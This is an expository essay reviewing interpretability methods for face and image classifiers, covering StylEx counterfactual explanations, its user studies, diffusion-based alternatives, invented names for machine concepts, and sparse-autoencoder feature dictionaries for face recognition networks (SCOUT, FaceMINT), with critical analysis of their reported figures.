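StylEx starts with a trained classifier and leaves it unchanged. The researchers applied it to classifiers of perceived age and perceived gender, among others, all with at least 95% accuracy. For each classifier, they trained a StyleGAN2 image generator, which produces a picture from a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Earlier work had found that a single coordinate often controls one recognisable property.

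An encoder network turns a photograph into numbers. The generator uses these numbers and the classifier's output for the photograph to compute the style coordinates, then produces a face from those coordinates. Training rewards faces that look real and closely resemble the original.

A redrawn face could meet both demands and still lack the detail that the classifier responds to. The researchers therefore added a classifier loss, a penalty for redrawn faces that the classifier scores differently from the originals. If p is the classifier's probability of "young" for the photograph and p′ its probability for the redrawn face, the penalty is

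loss = p′ × ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) × ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

When both probabilities are 0.9, the loss is 0. If the redrawn face gets only 0.6, the loss is about 0.31, and training adjusts the generator to reduce it.

Training the generator with the classifier matters most when the evidence is small. For photographs of retinas, a generator trained without the classifier produced only healthy eyes, and changing up to ten of its coordinates never altered a diagnosis. With the classifier included, changing up to ten coordinates altered every diagnosis. For faces, including the classifier made almost no difference. Altering up to ten coordinates changed the age classification of 93.9% of photographs with the classifier in training and 93.0% without it, and the gender classification of 83.2% and 82.7% respectively. An earlier method of choosing coordinates changed only 16.9% of age classifications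 and 14.3% of gender classifications, so StylEx's success on faces comes mostly from its search procedure.

### How AttFind chooses features

To find what raises the classifier's score for "young", the search procedure, AttFind, takes photographs classified as old, moves each style coordinate up and down, and records how much the score changes. It picks the change with the largest average effect, sets aside every face on which that change alone had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

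Suppose there are three faces and three possible changes, and an increase above 1 counts as large:

| Change | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove glasses | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Smooth the skin | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Darken the hair | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

AttFind picks the glasses first and sets face 1 aside. On the other two faces, smoother skin now averages 0.15 and darker hair 0.95, so AttFind picks hair second, even though skin had the higher average at the start. This list covers more faces than a simple ranking would, but nothing on it explains face 3.

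AttFind also discards any coordinate that raises the average score both when it is increased and when it is decreased. Suppose a classifier treats faces of average length as young, and both long and short ones as old. Lengthening or shortening young faces would raise the score for "old", so AttFind would drop the coordinate for face length although the classifier relies on it.

### Matching a change to its examples

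To test whether people can recognise the features, the researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each question showed two animations on the left, in which a face flickered between its original and altered versions. Both showed the same feature, and participants chose which of two animations on the right showed it too. The wrong option showed a different feature. Guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives no total number of participants, but the sample questions in its online supplement each have ten answers.

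| Classifier | Correct with StylEx's top six features | Correct with the earlier method's top six |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96.0% | 78.3% |
| Perceived age | 98.3% | 85.0% |

The gap widens after allowing for guesses. A group that scored 98.3% would have known the answer about 97% of the time, and a group that scored 85% would have known it 70% of the time.

The result held up when van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, repeated the study with 30 people, who were right 94% of the time for gender and 97.8% for age. The researchers had too little computing time to train a new face generator, so they used the original study's trained weights and animations. Their study confirms that other people can recognise these features, but it did not test whether a newly trained generator would find the same ones.

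The task was fairly easy, however. A participant who noticed only that something changed around the eyes could rule out a moustache without knowing exactly what the feature was. Participants also judged changes in a face rather than single images. Slightly lighter skin is obvious when a face flickers between two versions, but the same person may be unable to say whether a stranger's skin counts as light in a single photograph. Someone reading an explanation of her own photograph has to judge a single image in this way.

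People's ability to recognise a feature also does not show that the classifier depends on it. With images of healthy and diseased leaves, participants did almost equally well using StylEx's features (91.6%) and the earlier method's (91.0%). But changing StylEx's top ten features changed the classification of 91.2% of the images, compared with 14.6% for the earlier method.

### Glasses, eyebrows and brightness

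In a second study, other participants watched four animations of one feature and described the most prominent change in one to four words. The researchers report that for every StylEx feature but one, all the descriptions had a word in common. With the earlier method, this was true of fewer than half the features.

Their main example is glasses. Every participant mentioned them when describing what the paper calls the age classifier's top feature, though the supplement ranks it third, after skin pigmentation and eyebrow thickness. The supplement reproduces six descriptions. In five, the glasses change in size or width, and the sixth is only "glasses". The researchers named the feature "Add/Remove Glasses", but none of the six people mentioned glasses appearing or disappearing. They agreed on the object but seem to have seen a different change from the one the researchers named. "Old, because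 you wear glasses" and "old, because your glasses are large" are different explanations, and only the first could apply to a woman with small glasses.

The six descriptions of an eyebrow feature differ in a similar way. Four people mentioned thickness and one mentioned darkness. The animation flickers back and forth, so "thicker" and "thinner" can both describe it, but a dark eyebrow isn't necessarily thick.

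The replication gives more detail on where descriptions diverged. Its 30 participants saw a mixture of features from the age and gender classifiers, and van de Geijn and colleagues counted the most common words for each:

| Most common word | Share of descriptions using it | Next most common word |
|---|---|---|
| moustache | 93% | facial (7%) |
| eyebrow | 90% | thick (17%) |
| glasses | 90% | size (13%) |
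| eye | 77% | colour (47%) |
| mouth | 70% | open (40%) |
| bright | 37% | skin (30%) |
| tooth | 30% | lip (10%) |

They conclude that for each feature except skin colour, most people used the same word, although in their table "tooth" also falls short of a majority. The common words mostly name a part of the face or something worn on it. Words for what happens to the part are much rarer, as in the original study.

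The skin feature is the most important exception. It is probably the feature the supplement calls "Skin Pigmentation" and ranks first for the age classifier, since no other feature on either classifier's list concerns skin. People had little trouble recognising it. If each feature had the same number of questions, about 90% of the answers on this one would have been right even if it accounted for every error in the original age study. But people described it differently, using "bright", "skin" or "light".

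Those words suggest different faults in the classifier. If it responds to pigment, it may judge age differently for people with darker skin, whereas if it responds to brightness, it could be reacting to the photographer's lighting. "Skin pigmentation" is the researchers' interpretation of the animation, and neither study tested whether it is correct.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of image-recognition networks, separates recognising from naming more directly. According to its instructions, participants mark where a visual element is strongest in an image in one task and describe the element in a sentence in another. They never receive a name for it, so researchers can check whether people who mark the same places also use the same words.

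### What the animations can miss

StyleGAN2 learns to produce realistic faces, so its coordinates mostly control things that look like ordinary variation between faces. Classifiers can also react to tiny pixel changes that mean nothing to people, known as adversarial examples. The StylEx researchers reject these as explanations because people can't interpret them. That is reasonable for explaining something to a person, but it also means that people find StylEx's features recognisable partly because the method looks for recognisable ones. If a classifier relied on faint pixel patterns in ordinary photographs, StylEx could miss them and still return a list of clear, visible features. The classifier loss wouldn't necessarily help, because a generator could keep it low by reproducing the pattern without giving it a coordinate of its own.

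A single coordinate may also change several things. One of the age features in the supplement is labeled "Lips Thickness & Position", which names two. Participants in the second study had to describe the *single* most prominent change, so their answers can't show what else changed. If the coordinate for glasses also smoothed the skin under the eyes, participants would write "glasses" even though the classifier might be responding to the skin.

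There is some reason to check this for glasses, because adding them almost never changed the answer of Bjøru and colleagues' age classifier. Both results can be true, since the classifiers had different training data and a feature can shift many scores without changing many answers. Photographing people with and without their own glasses would show how much the glasses contribute.

The user studies also covered only the top six features, which people identified, while the figures of 93.9% and 83.2% come from changing up to ten. For cats and dogs, changing the top ten features changed only 25% of the classifications. Changing 94% took 40 features, more than most people in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study wanted to read. Even a successful change may not reveal the reason for the original decision. Darker hair and smoother skin might change a man's classification from "old" to "young" even if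 the classifier had classified him as old because of the proportions of his face.

Lang and Mosseri (2022) add in *Introducing StylEx* that the method explains a classifier, not reality. If thicker eyebrows make the classifier more likely to label a face as young, that may only reflect who was in its training photographs.

The method also requires a lot of computation. The original researchers told van de Geijn and colleagues that training took about a week on eight graphics processors, and every new classifier needs its own generator.

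### Keeping the change in one place

Most newer methods replace StyleGAN2 with diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. Several try to leave the image unchanged outside the edited region. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a heat-map method to find the region that matters for the classification, then alters that region until the classification changes. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses masks to make the edits more precise, and *CLEAR* (2026) focuses on preserving the regions that should not change.

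Restricting edits to one region of the face should help with glasses, because a method that can redraw only the area around the eyes can't also turn the hair grey. It helps less with lips, because their colour and shape occupy the same pixels, and very little with skin tone or facial proportions, which aren't confined to one region.

Other methods still use words. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) explains age and gender classifiers using a text-to-image model, which generates images from written prompts, and its features have names such as "eyebrow", "make-up" and "bangs". Adding the generated faces to the training data made both classifiers more accurate on people with make-up or bangs, so these faces are useful for repairing a network. But a search that starts from phrases is unlikely to find a feature that no phrase describes. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion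 Models* (2026) also combines generated images with concepts, which again raises the question of whether people agree on those concepts.

Viewers may still interpret better pictures differently. In a user study, *Explaining in Diffusion* compares its edits with heat maps and with StylEx. In one example, the edit changes the shape of a bird's beak, while the heat map marks both the beak and the wing. The edit is clearly more specific, but that doesn't show that two viewers would describe the new beak in the same way.

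### New words for machine concepts

If people recognise the skin feature but don't agree on what to call it, somebody could invent a name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim recommend this for machine concepts in general. They argue that an invented word spares people long descriptions and reminds them that the network's feature may not match a concept they already have. Anyone who reads "skin pigmentation", by contrast, will assume that the feature matches their own idea of pigmentation.

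They acknowledge that a name only makes it possible to refer to a concept. People still have to learn what it means, and the concept has to be close enough to what they already know. Their best evidence that this can work comes from chess, where researchers extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four of the world's top grandmasters. But these players had practised chess all their lives.

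They consider the objection that researchers should instead map every feature of a network exactly. They answer that such a map would grow with the network, and that a complete wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system has not been enough to understand the worm.

The later tests all use language models. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to a model's vocabulary without changing the rest of the model. They trained each word on sample answers with some property, such as flattery or brevity, then used the word to ask the model for answers of that kind. On average, the words produced 92% of the difference between the model's usual answers and the samples, though a word for long answers produced only 36%.

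They also asked the model what its new words meant. For a word that produced one-sentence answers, the model gave "lack" as one synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" did cut the model's replies from about 43 sentences to 16 on average, and it made a different model much briefer too, even though the synonym looks like an error. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". A label can therefore work reliably for machines and still be meaningless or misleading to people.

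A smaller study gives less reason to prefer new words to old ones. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. The first did about as well as plain English instructions (95.5% of the difference against 94.8%), and the second did worse (69.2% against 85.7%). One of the main advantages claimed for new words is that they combine easily with other words, but when both words were used together, the score for child-friendliness fell to 23.4%. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success with combinations, partly because they trained words together.

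None of these tests involves images, and they mostly measure whether a machine can learn a word. To explain a face with a word, people have to learn it too. StylEx's animations would make this straightforward to test. Researchers could show two groups the same examples of the skin feature, give only one group an invented name for it, and have both sort single photographs of new faces. If the group with the name sorted no more consistently than the other, the name would be at most a convenience.

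Even a word that passed might not last, because a name for one classifier's feature may mean nothing once developers retrain the classifier. Expert vocabularies don't have this problem because they are based on muscles and bones, which are the same in every clinic.

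## Sparse features in face recognition networks

StylEx explains classifiers for familiar attributes, such as whether a face looks young. Developers train face recognition networks, however, only to tell people apart. This training doesn't refer to noses, beards or age, so the networks may rely on properties nobody has named. Researchers at the University of Ljubljana recently broke down the output of such networks into thousands of features and tried to name them.

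### From photograph to similarity score

A face recognition network turns a photograph into a *face template*, which is a list of 512 numbers in the networks discussed here. Training rewards the network for giving similar templates to photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones to photographs of different people. To compare templates x and y, a system calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x₅₁₂y₅₁₂) / (length of x × length of y)

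The system reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. *FaceMINT* (Rot, Jutreša and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 0.25 for the network AdaFace and 0.2 for the network SwinFace. Such low thresholds can work because two random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so their similarity is near 0.

*SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis by Terhörst and colleagues as evidence that templates contain more than identity, and a 2025 study by Leroy and colleagues that links the geometry of templates to facial attributes. It also describes work by Plesh and colleagues (2024), who found directions in template space that correspond to regions such as the eyes or nose, or to pose, lighting and expression. Naming a region specifies where a face changes along a direction, but not how it changes.

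In the gender classifier, later layers could discard information about sideburns that an early layer had encoded. No layers follow the template, and all 512 of its numbers enter the similarity score, so a property that changes the template will also change the score for at least some pairs of photographs.

### Rebuilding a template from a dictionary

According to Rot and colleagues, none of the 512 numbers has a clear meaning by itself, because each one mixes several properties. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the template as a sum of entries from a learned dictionary:

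x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x̂ is the reconstructed template and b is a constant. Each d is a dictionary entry, a list of 512 numbers that gives a direction in template space. Each z is the activity of that entry for this face. An encoder calculates the z values from the template and sets all but the strongest to zero. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimize the squared distance between x and x̂.

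The reasoning behind this design, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, is that a large dataset may contain many concepts but a single item usually contains only a few. A network that has to describe each item with a few entries may therefore learn one entry per concept. Most such work has been on language models, but *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied the idea to face templates.

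Suppose templates had only two numbers, and the dictionary contained (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The template (0.6, 0.8) equals 0.6 times the first entry plus 0.8 times the second, but it also equals the third entry alone. A sparse autoencoder favours the description that uses fewer entries, which here is the third entry alone. Without that entry, it would need the first two, so the description of a face depends on the dictionary as well as on the network.

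### Searching for "bald"

Todorov and colleagues trained a dictionary of 8,192 entries for each of four face recognition networks, using about 17 million templates. On average, 32 entries are active per face. Their method, SCOUT, starts with a phrase and looks for an entry that fits it.

For "bald", the researchers use CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. CLIP compares each photograph with three descriptions of baldness, such as "hairless head", and three of the opposite, such as "thick hair". The 1,024 highest-scoring and 1,024 lowest-scoring photographs become the examples. Each entry then receives a score:

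selectivity = (share of bald examples that activate the entry) − (share of other examples that activate it)

The researchers run a second check on the ten highest-scoring entries. For each one, they collect the 10,000 photographs, each of a different person, that activate it most strongly. They keep the entry only if CLIP classifies the person as bald in at least 80% of these photographs.

Finally, they add the entry d to a template x. Both are scaled to length 1, and the new template is x + αd, scaled back to length 1, where α is the strength of the change. A decoder, a network trained to turn templates back into pictures, draws the face before and after the change. CLIP scores both pictures for baldness, using new descriptions.

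In each of the four networks, the researchers found an entry for "bald" that passed the check, with agreement between 92.3% and 100%. Adding it at a strength of 0.4 raised the baldness score, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.28 to 0.53, depending on the network.

They also compared SCOUT with StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter, which edit the picture instead of the template. In each cell below, the first number is the largest rise in the concept's score, and the second is the similarity between the original and edited templates at that point.

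| Concept | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.49 | 0.88, 0.55 |
| Smiling | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.66 |
| East Asian | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.46 |

The first numbers are higher than a typical result because a rise counts if at least a tenth of the edits reach it. SCOUT changed the score about as much as the other methods for the first three concepts and less for "East Asian", but it kept the template much closer to the original.

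The similarity figures aren't fully comparable, however. The other two methods run the edited picture through the recognition network again, so their figures reflect everything that the edit changed. SCOUT compares the template before and after the addition, without showing the redrawn face to the network. If the entry is perpendicular to the template, simple geometry determines the result:

similarity = 1 / √(1 + α²)

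This gives 0.98 for a strength of 0.2 and 0.93 for 0.4, almost exactly the figures Todorov and colleagues report for "bald". SCOUT's similarity therefore mostly measures how far the researchers moved the template, whatever the entry means. Todorov and colleagues point out that the comparison also helps the other methods, because it starts from their reconstruction of each photograph and ignores any loss up to that point.

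### CLIP as the judge

No person judged whether SCOUT's names fit. CLIP chose the example photographs, checked the entries and measured the results. Measuring the results with new descriptions guards against quirks of wording, but if CLIP's representation of "East Asian" is distorted, the distortion affects every step.

CLIP can be a poor guide to which features matter. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's representations of images and looked for the features that encode gender. When they removed the features chosen by CLIP scores, the gender skew in CelebA search results rose from 0.114 to 0.165, where 0 means no skew. Removing features chosen by comparing labelled photographs of men and women reduced the skew to 0.035. SCOUT has safeguards that this test lacked, including the check on the 10,000 strongest photographs.

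Todorov and colleagues used a second decoder for one of the networks to check that the changes didn't come from the way the first decoder draws faces. Both decoders changed the face in the expected direction for "smiling", "overweight", "gray beard" and "sunglasses", but by different amounts. For one face, the same change to the template raised the smiling score by 0.32 with one decoder and 0.94 with the other.

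A name can also fit an entry's strongest photographs even when the entry misses many examples of the concept. CLIP classified 83.9% of the strongest photographs for the "smiling" entry as smiling, but the entry's selectivity was only 0.249. An average entry is active for about 0.4% of faces, so this one probably responds to few unsmiling faces. If so, it was active for only about a quarter of the smiling examples, even though CLIP had chosen these as the clearest smiles among some 17 million photographs. The entry being inactive therefore doesn't show that a person isn't smiling.

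Like the 95% threshold for CelebA's labels, the 80% threshold doesn't correct for chance. If half of all photographs show a smile, an entry unrelated to smiling would score 50%. SCOUT also found a concept for dots on the forehead, which are rare, so an entry unrelated to them would score close to 0.

A name may also be too broad. Rot and colleagues found an entry they called "bald white men". An automatic classifier labelled the faces in 172 of its 256 strongest photographs as white, so even that name is only roughly right. SCOUT would accept "bald" as a name for such an entry, because nearly all of its strongest photographs show bald people. Readers would then expect the entry to respond equally to bald Black men. SCOUT could reveal the problem if someone also searched for the narrower phrase, but they would have to suspect the problem first.

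### What 89 people called the features

Rot and colleagues used FaceMINT, a software library for inspecting face recognition networks, to look for features without first choosing a phrase to describe them. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on both AdaFace and SwinFace. SwinFace also estimates age, expression and other attributes, so some of its features may reflect that training. For each feature they inspected, two examiners independently looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated it most, and the feature was named only if they agreed on what the photographs had in common.

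The researchers then showed the photographs for eleven named entries to 89 people, most of them not experts in the field, and asked them to describe in their own words what the photographs had in common.

| Examiners' name for the entry | Participants who described something similar |
|---|---|
| Caricatures, comics | 98.9% |
| Infants | 97.7% |
| Older men, beards | 97.7% |
| Bald white men | 97.7% |
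| Young male Asians | 95.5% |
| Mouth obstructed | 95.5% |
| Bindi (a forehead dot) | 88.8% |
| Overweight | 59.6% |
| Squinting | 24.7% |
| Red cheeks | 19.1% |
| Large forehead | 16.9% |

As with CelebA's labels, people agreed about objects and obvious groups of faces, but much less about forehead size or cheek colour. For the last three entries, agreement between two examiners poorly predicted what other people would see.

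The scoring was generous, counting "baldness" as agreeing with "bald white men", "asian guys" with "young male Asians", and "elliptical head shape" with "large forehead". The high figures therefore show agreement on at least part of a name. The low figures don't prove that the concepts are missing, because a set of photographs can have several things in common. For the large-forehead set, some participants mentioned pointy noses or direct eye contact. Asking people to sort new faces by forehead size would be a better test.

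An entry with an obvious name may respond to something else. The 256 photographs that most strongly activate the "bindi" entry show only 41 people, and 92 of the photographs show the same person. Because the network was trained to recognise people, the entry might respond to a group of similar-looking women whose most noticeable shared feature is the bindi. To check this, the researchers digitally removed the bindi from 62 photographs. The entry's average activity fell from 1.73 to 0.39, so it responds mainly to the bindi, though perhaps not only to it.

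Removing beards from 16 photographs reduced the activity of the entry labelled "older men, beards" from 1.67 to 0. The number of active entries stayed at about 940, and Rot and colleagues conclude that only the beard entry had switched off. But other entries could have switched on or off, or changed in strength, without changing the total. The similarity between the original and edited templates was only 0.73. Active entries in this dictionary have an average activity of about 1.95, so the beard entry was weaker than average, and switching it off alone should barely have changed the template unless its dictionary vector was unusually long. Most of the change must have come from other entries.

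### Entries without names

Each of FaceMINT's eight dictionaries has 65,536 entries. Rot and colleagues sampled 200 from each, choosing from those active in between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 photographs. Entries active in more photographs rarely had a recognisable pattern, and those active in fewer had too few photographs to judge. They write that relatively few entries have an apparent meaning, but they don't give a count. The paper lists 16 names, equal to 1% of the 1,600 entries sampled, but it presents them as examples, so the examiners may have named more.

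SCOUT also doesn't show how many entries lack a name, because an entry that matches none of the phrases tried never comes up. The researchers could estimate this number by testing a long list of phrases and counting the entries that match none of them. They report that one concept takes less than five minutes on a single graphics card, so a thousand would take at most about three and a half days. Some of the unmatched entries might still have an ordinary name that wasn't on the list.

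Naming every entry in SCOUT's dictionaries would still not describe the whole template. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity with the originals of between 0.77 and 0.83, depending on the network. If a template has length 1 and similarity c to its reconstruction, the part that points in the reconstruction's direction has length c. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the rest is 1 − c²:

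1 − 0.83² = 0.31

1 − 0.77² = 0.41

Roughly 31% to 41% of each template's squared length therefore lies outside the reconstruction's direction. Todorov and colleagues describe the reconstruction error as low, at 0.0006 to 0.0008, but this seems to be an average over the template's 512 numbers, since 0.0008 times 512 is 0.41, which matches the 41% above.

Squared length doesn't measure importance. The missing part may be mostly irrelevant variation between photographs, or it may contain much of what distinguishes one person from another. If so, it could decide whether two faces match, because the missing parts of two templates can raise their similarity by as much as about 0.4, which is more than AdaFace's threshold of 0.25. Matching people using only the reconstructions would show how much the missing part matters, but Todorov and colleagues don't report such a test. Their goal was a compact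 dictionary that is quick to search, not exact reconstruction.

FaceMINT's reconstructions are nearly perfect, with similarities of 0.9998 and 1.0000 in the two cases that Todorov and colleagues list, but they need far more active entries. Judging by the reported errors, about 24% of the variation in AdaFace's templates remained unexplained with 50 active entries per face. The unexplained share was about 10% with 200 entries and fell to almost nothing only with 400.

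A list of 400 entries is hardly simpler than a template of 512 numbers. Any 512 independent directions can reproduce every template exactly, even if they are meaningless, so a nearly perfect reconstruction from 400 entries is weak evidence that the network represents faces in those terms. The dictionary with the beard entry uses about 940 entries per face, more than the template's 512 numbers. SCOUT uses 32 on average, which happens to be the maximum length Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend for an explanation, but it leaves out about a third of the template.

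### Changing an entry without losing the person

To test whether their edits preserve identity, Todorov and colleagues took pairs of photographs and added each dictionary entry in turn, at a strength of 1, to one template in each pair. They used a matching threshold at which 1% of pairs of different people wrongly match. Before the edits, the networks failed to match 0.20% to 0.33% of pairs showing the same person. After the edits, the average failure rate was 0.41% to 0.43%, and the worst entry for any network raised the rate from 0.23% to 0.73%. Todorov and colleagues conclude that matching was essentially unchanged.

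That describes the error rates fairly, but it doesn't show that the entries have little to do with identity. If a template and an entry both have length 1 and are perpendicular, their sum has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to the original template. If a second photograph of the same person has a similarity of 0.60 to the original template and is also perpendicular to the entry, its similarity to the changed template is 0.60 × 0.71, or about 0.42, which is still above a threshold of 0.25. Only pairs that started between 0.25 and about 0.35 would stop matching. Adding a random direction with no meaning would do just as little harm.

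The researchers also report only missed matches, so their test would not detect false ones. Suppose a stranger's template is perpendicular to the original but has a similarity of 0.4 to the entry. Adding the entry to the original raises the similarity between the two templates from 0 to 0.4 × 0.71, or 0.28, and the system would wrongly match them. In this way, adding "East Asian" to a template might make it match more East Asian strangers.

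To find out which features carry identity, it would be better to divide up the similarity score itself. A template is the sum of the part that comes from named entries, the part that comes from unnamed entries, and whatever the dictionary misses. Its similarity to another template of length 1 is the sum of what each part contributes:

similarity = (named part · y) + (unnamed part · y) + (missing part · y)

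The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If two photographs of one woman had a similarity of 0.60, made up of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25, the named features would explain very little of the match. Neither paper reports such a breakdown. The named entries may well contribute little, because many of them describe things that vary between photographs of the same person, such as a smile, sunglasses or a baseball cap. Training a network to recognise people should tend to reduce the weight it gives such things.

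### Whether another dictionary would contain the same features

Todorov and colleagues conclude that face templates "admit direct, interpretable semantic control". Their results support this for a few properties, because adding a property's dictionary entry to a template changes the redrawn face as the entry's name suggests. It is less certain that the entries are the network's own features, because another dictionary might divide the same templates differently.

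*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Leask and colleagues (2025) to show that sparse features are not the only possible decomposition of a network's activity. It also cites Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual features can differ between separately trained autoencoders even when they occupy similar subspaces. For example, two features may span the same plane in every training run but point in different directions within it. One pair of directions may then match familiar words while another does not, as with the axes of human face space.

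An autoencoder has two directions for each feature, the encoder weights that detect it and the dictionary entry that helps rebuild the input. Bărbălau and colleagues also question which of the two represents the feature. When they removed gender information from CLIP's representations, using the encoder weights left about half as much skew as using the dictionary entries (0.035 against 0.067). SCOUT adds dictionary entries to templates, and using the encoder weights instead might give different results, but removing information is a different task from adding it.

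Some evidence suggests that at least the broad features are stable. Rot and colleagues found many of the same concepts in AdaFace and SwinFace, and Todorov and colleagues found an entry for "bald" in all four of their networks. However, the best match among 8,192 entries is likely to fit a property as obvious as baldness, even if the rest of the dictionary changes completely. Neither paper reports training the same kind of autoencoder twice on one network and comparing the entries. If the entries differ between runs, retraining the autoencoder could make their names useless even if the face recognition network stays the same.

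Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. They discuss several negative results, including an evaluation of 113 text classification tasks in which classifiers using sparse features did no better than classifiers using the language model's original representation. They suggest this is because the autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original. Sparse features did better when researchers didn't know what to look for, such as when they wanted to learn what makes people click on a headline. They don't rule out uses with known concepts, where some results have been more positive.

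By this distinction, SCOUT acts on known concepts, because someone has to supply the word "bald". A classifier trained directly on templates might find a direction for baldness just as well, but Todorov and colleagues don't make that comparison. FaceMINT is closer to the use Peng and colleagues recommend, because its examiners started with the photographs and then looked for a name.

An "unknown" concept here is one that the researcher couldn't have predicted would matter. It can still have a name, since Peng and colleagues define concepts by descriptions in ordinary language. They recommend that once a feature has such a description, researchers should label the data for the described property and check whether that property behaves as the feature did. That should work for baseball caps. But few of the 89 participants came up with "large forehead" themselves, and the annotators might disagree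 about it as much as they did about pointy noses.
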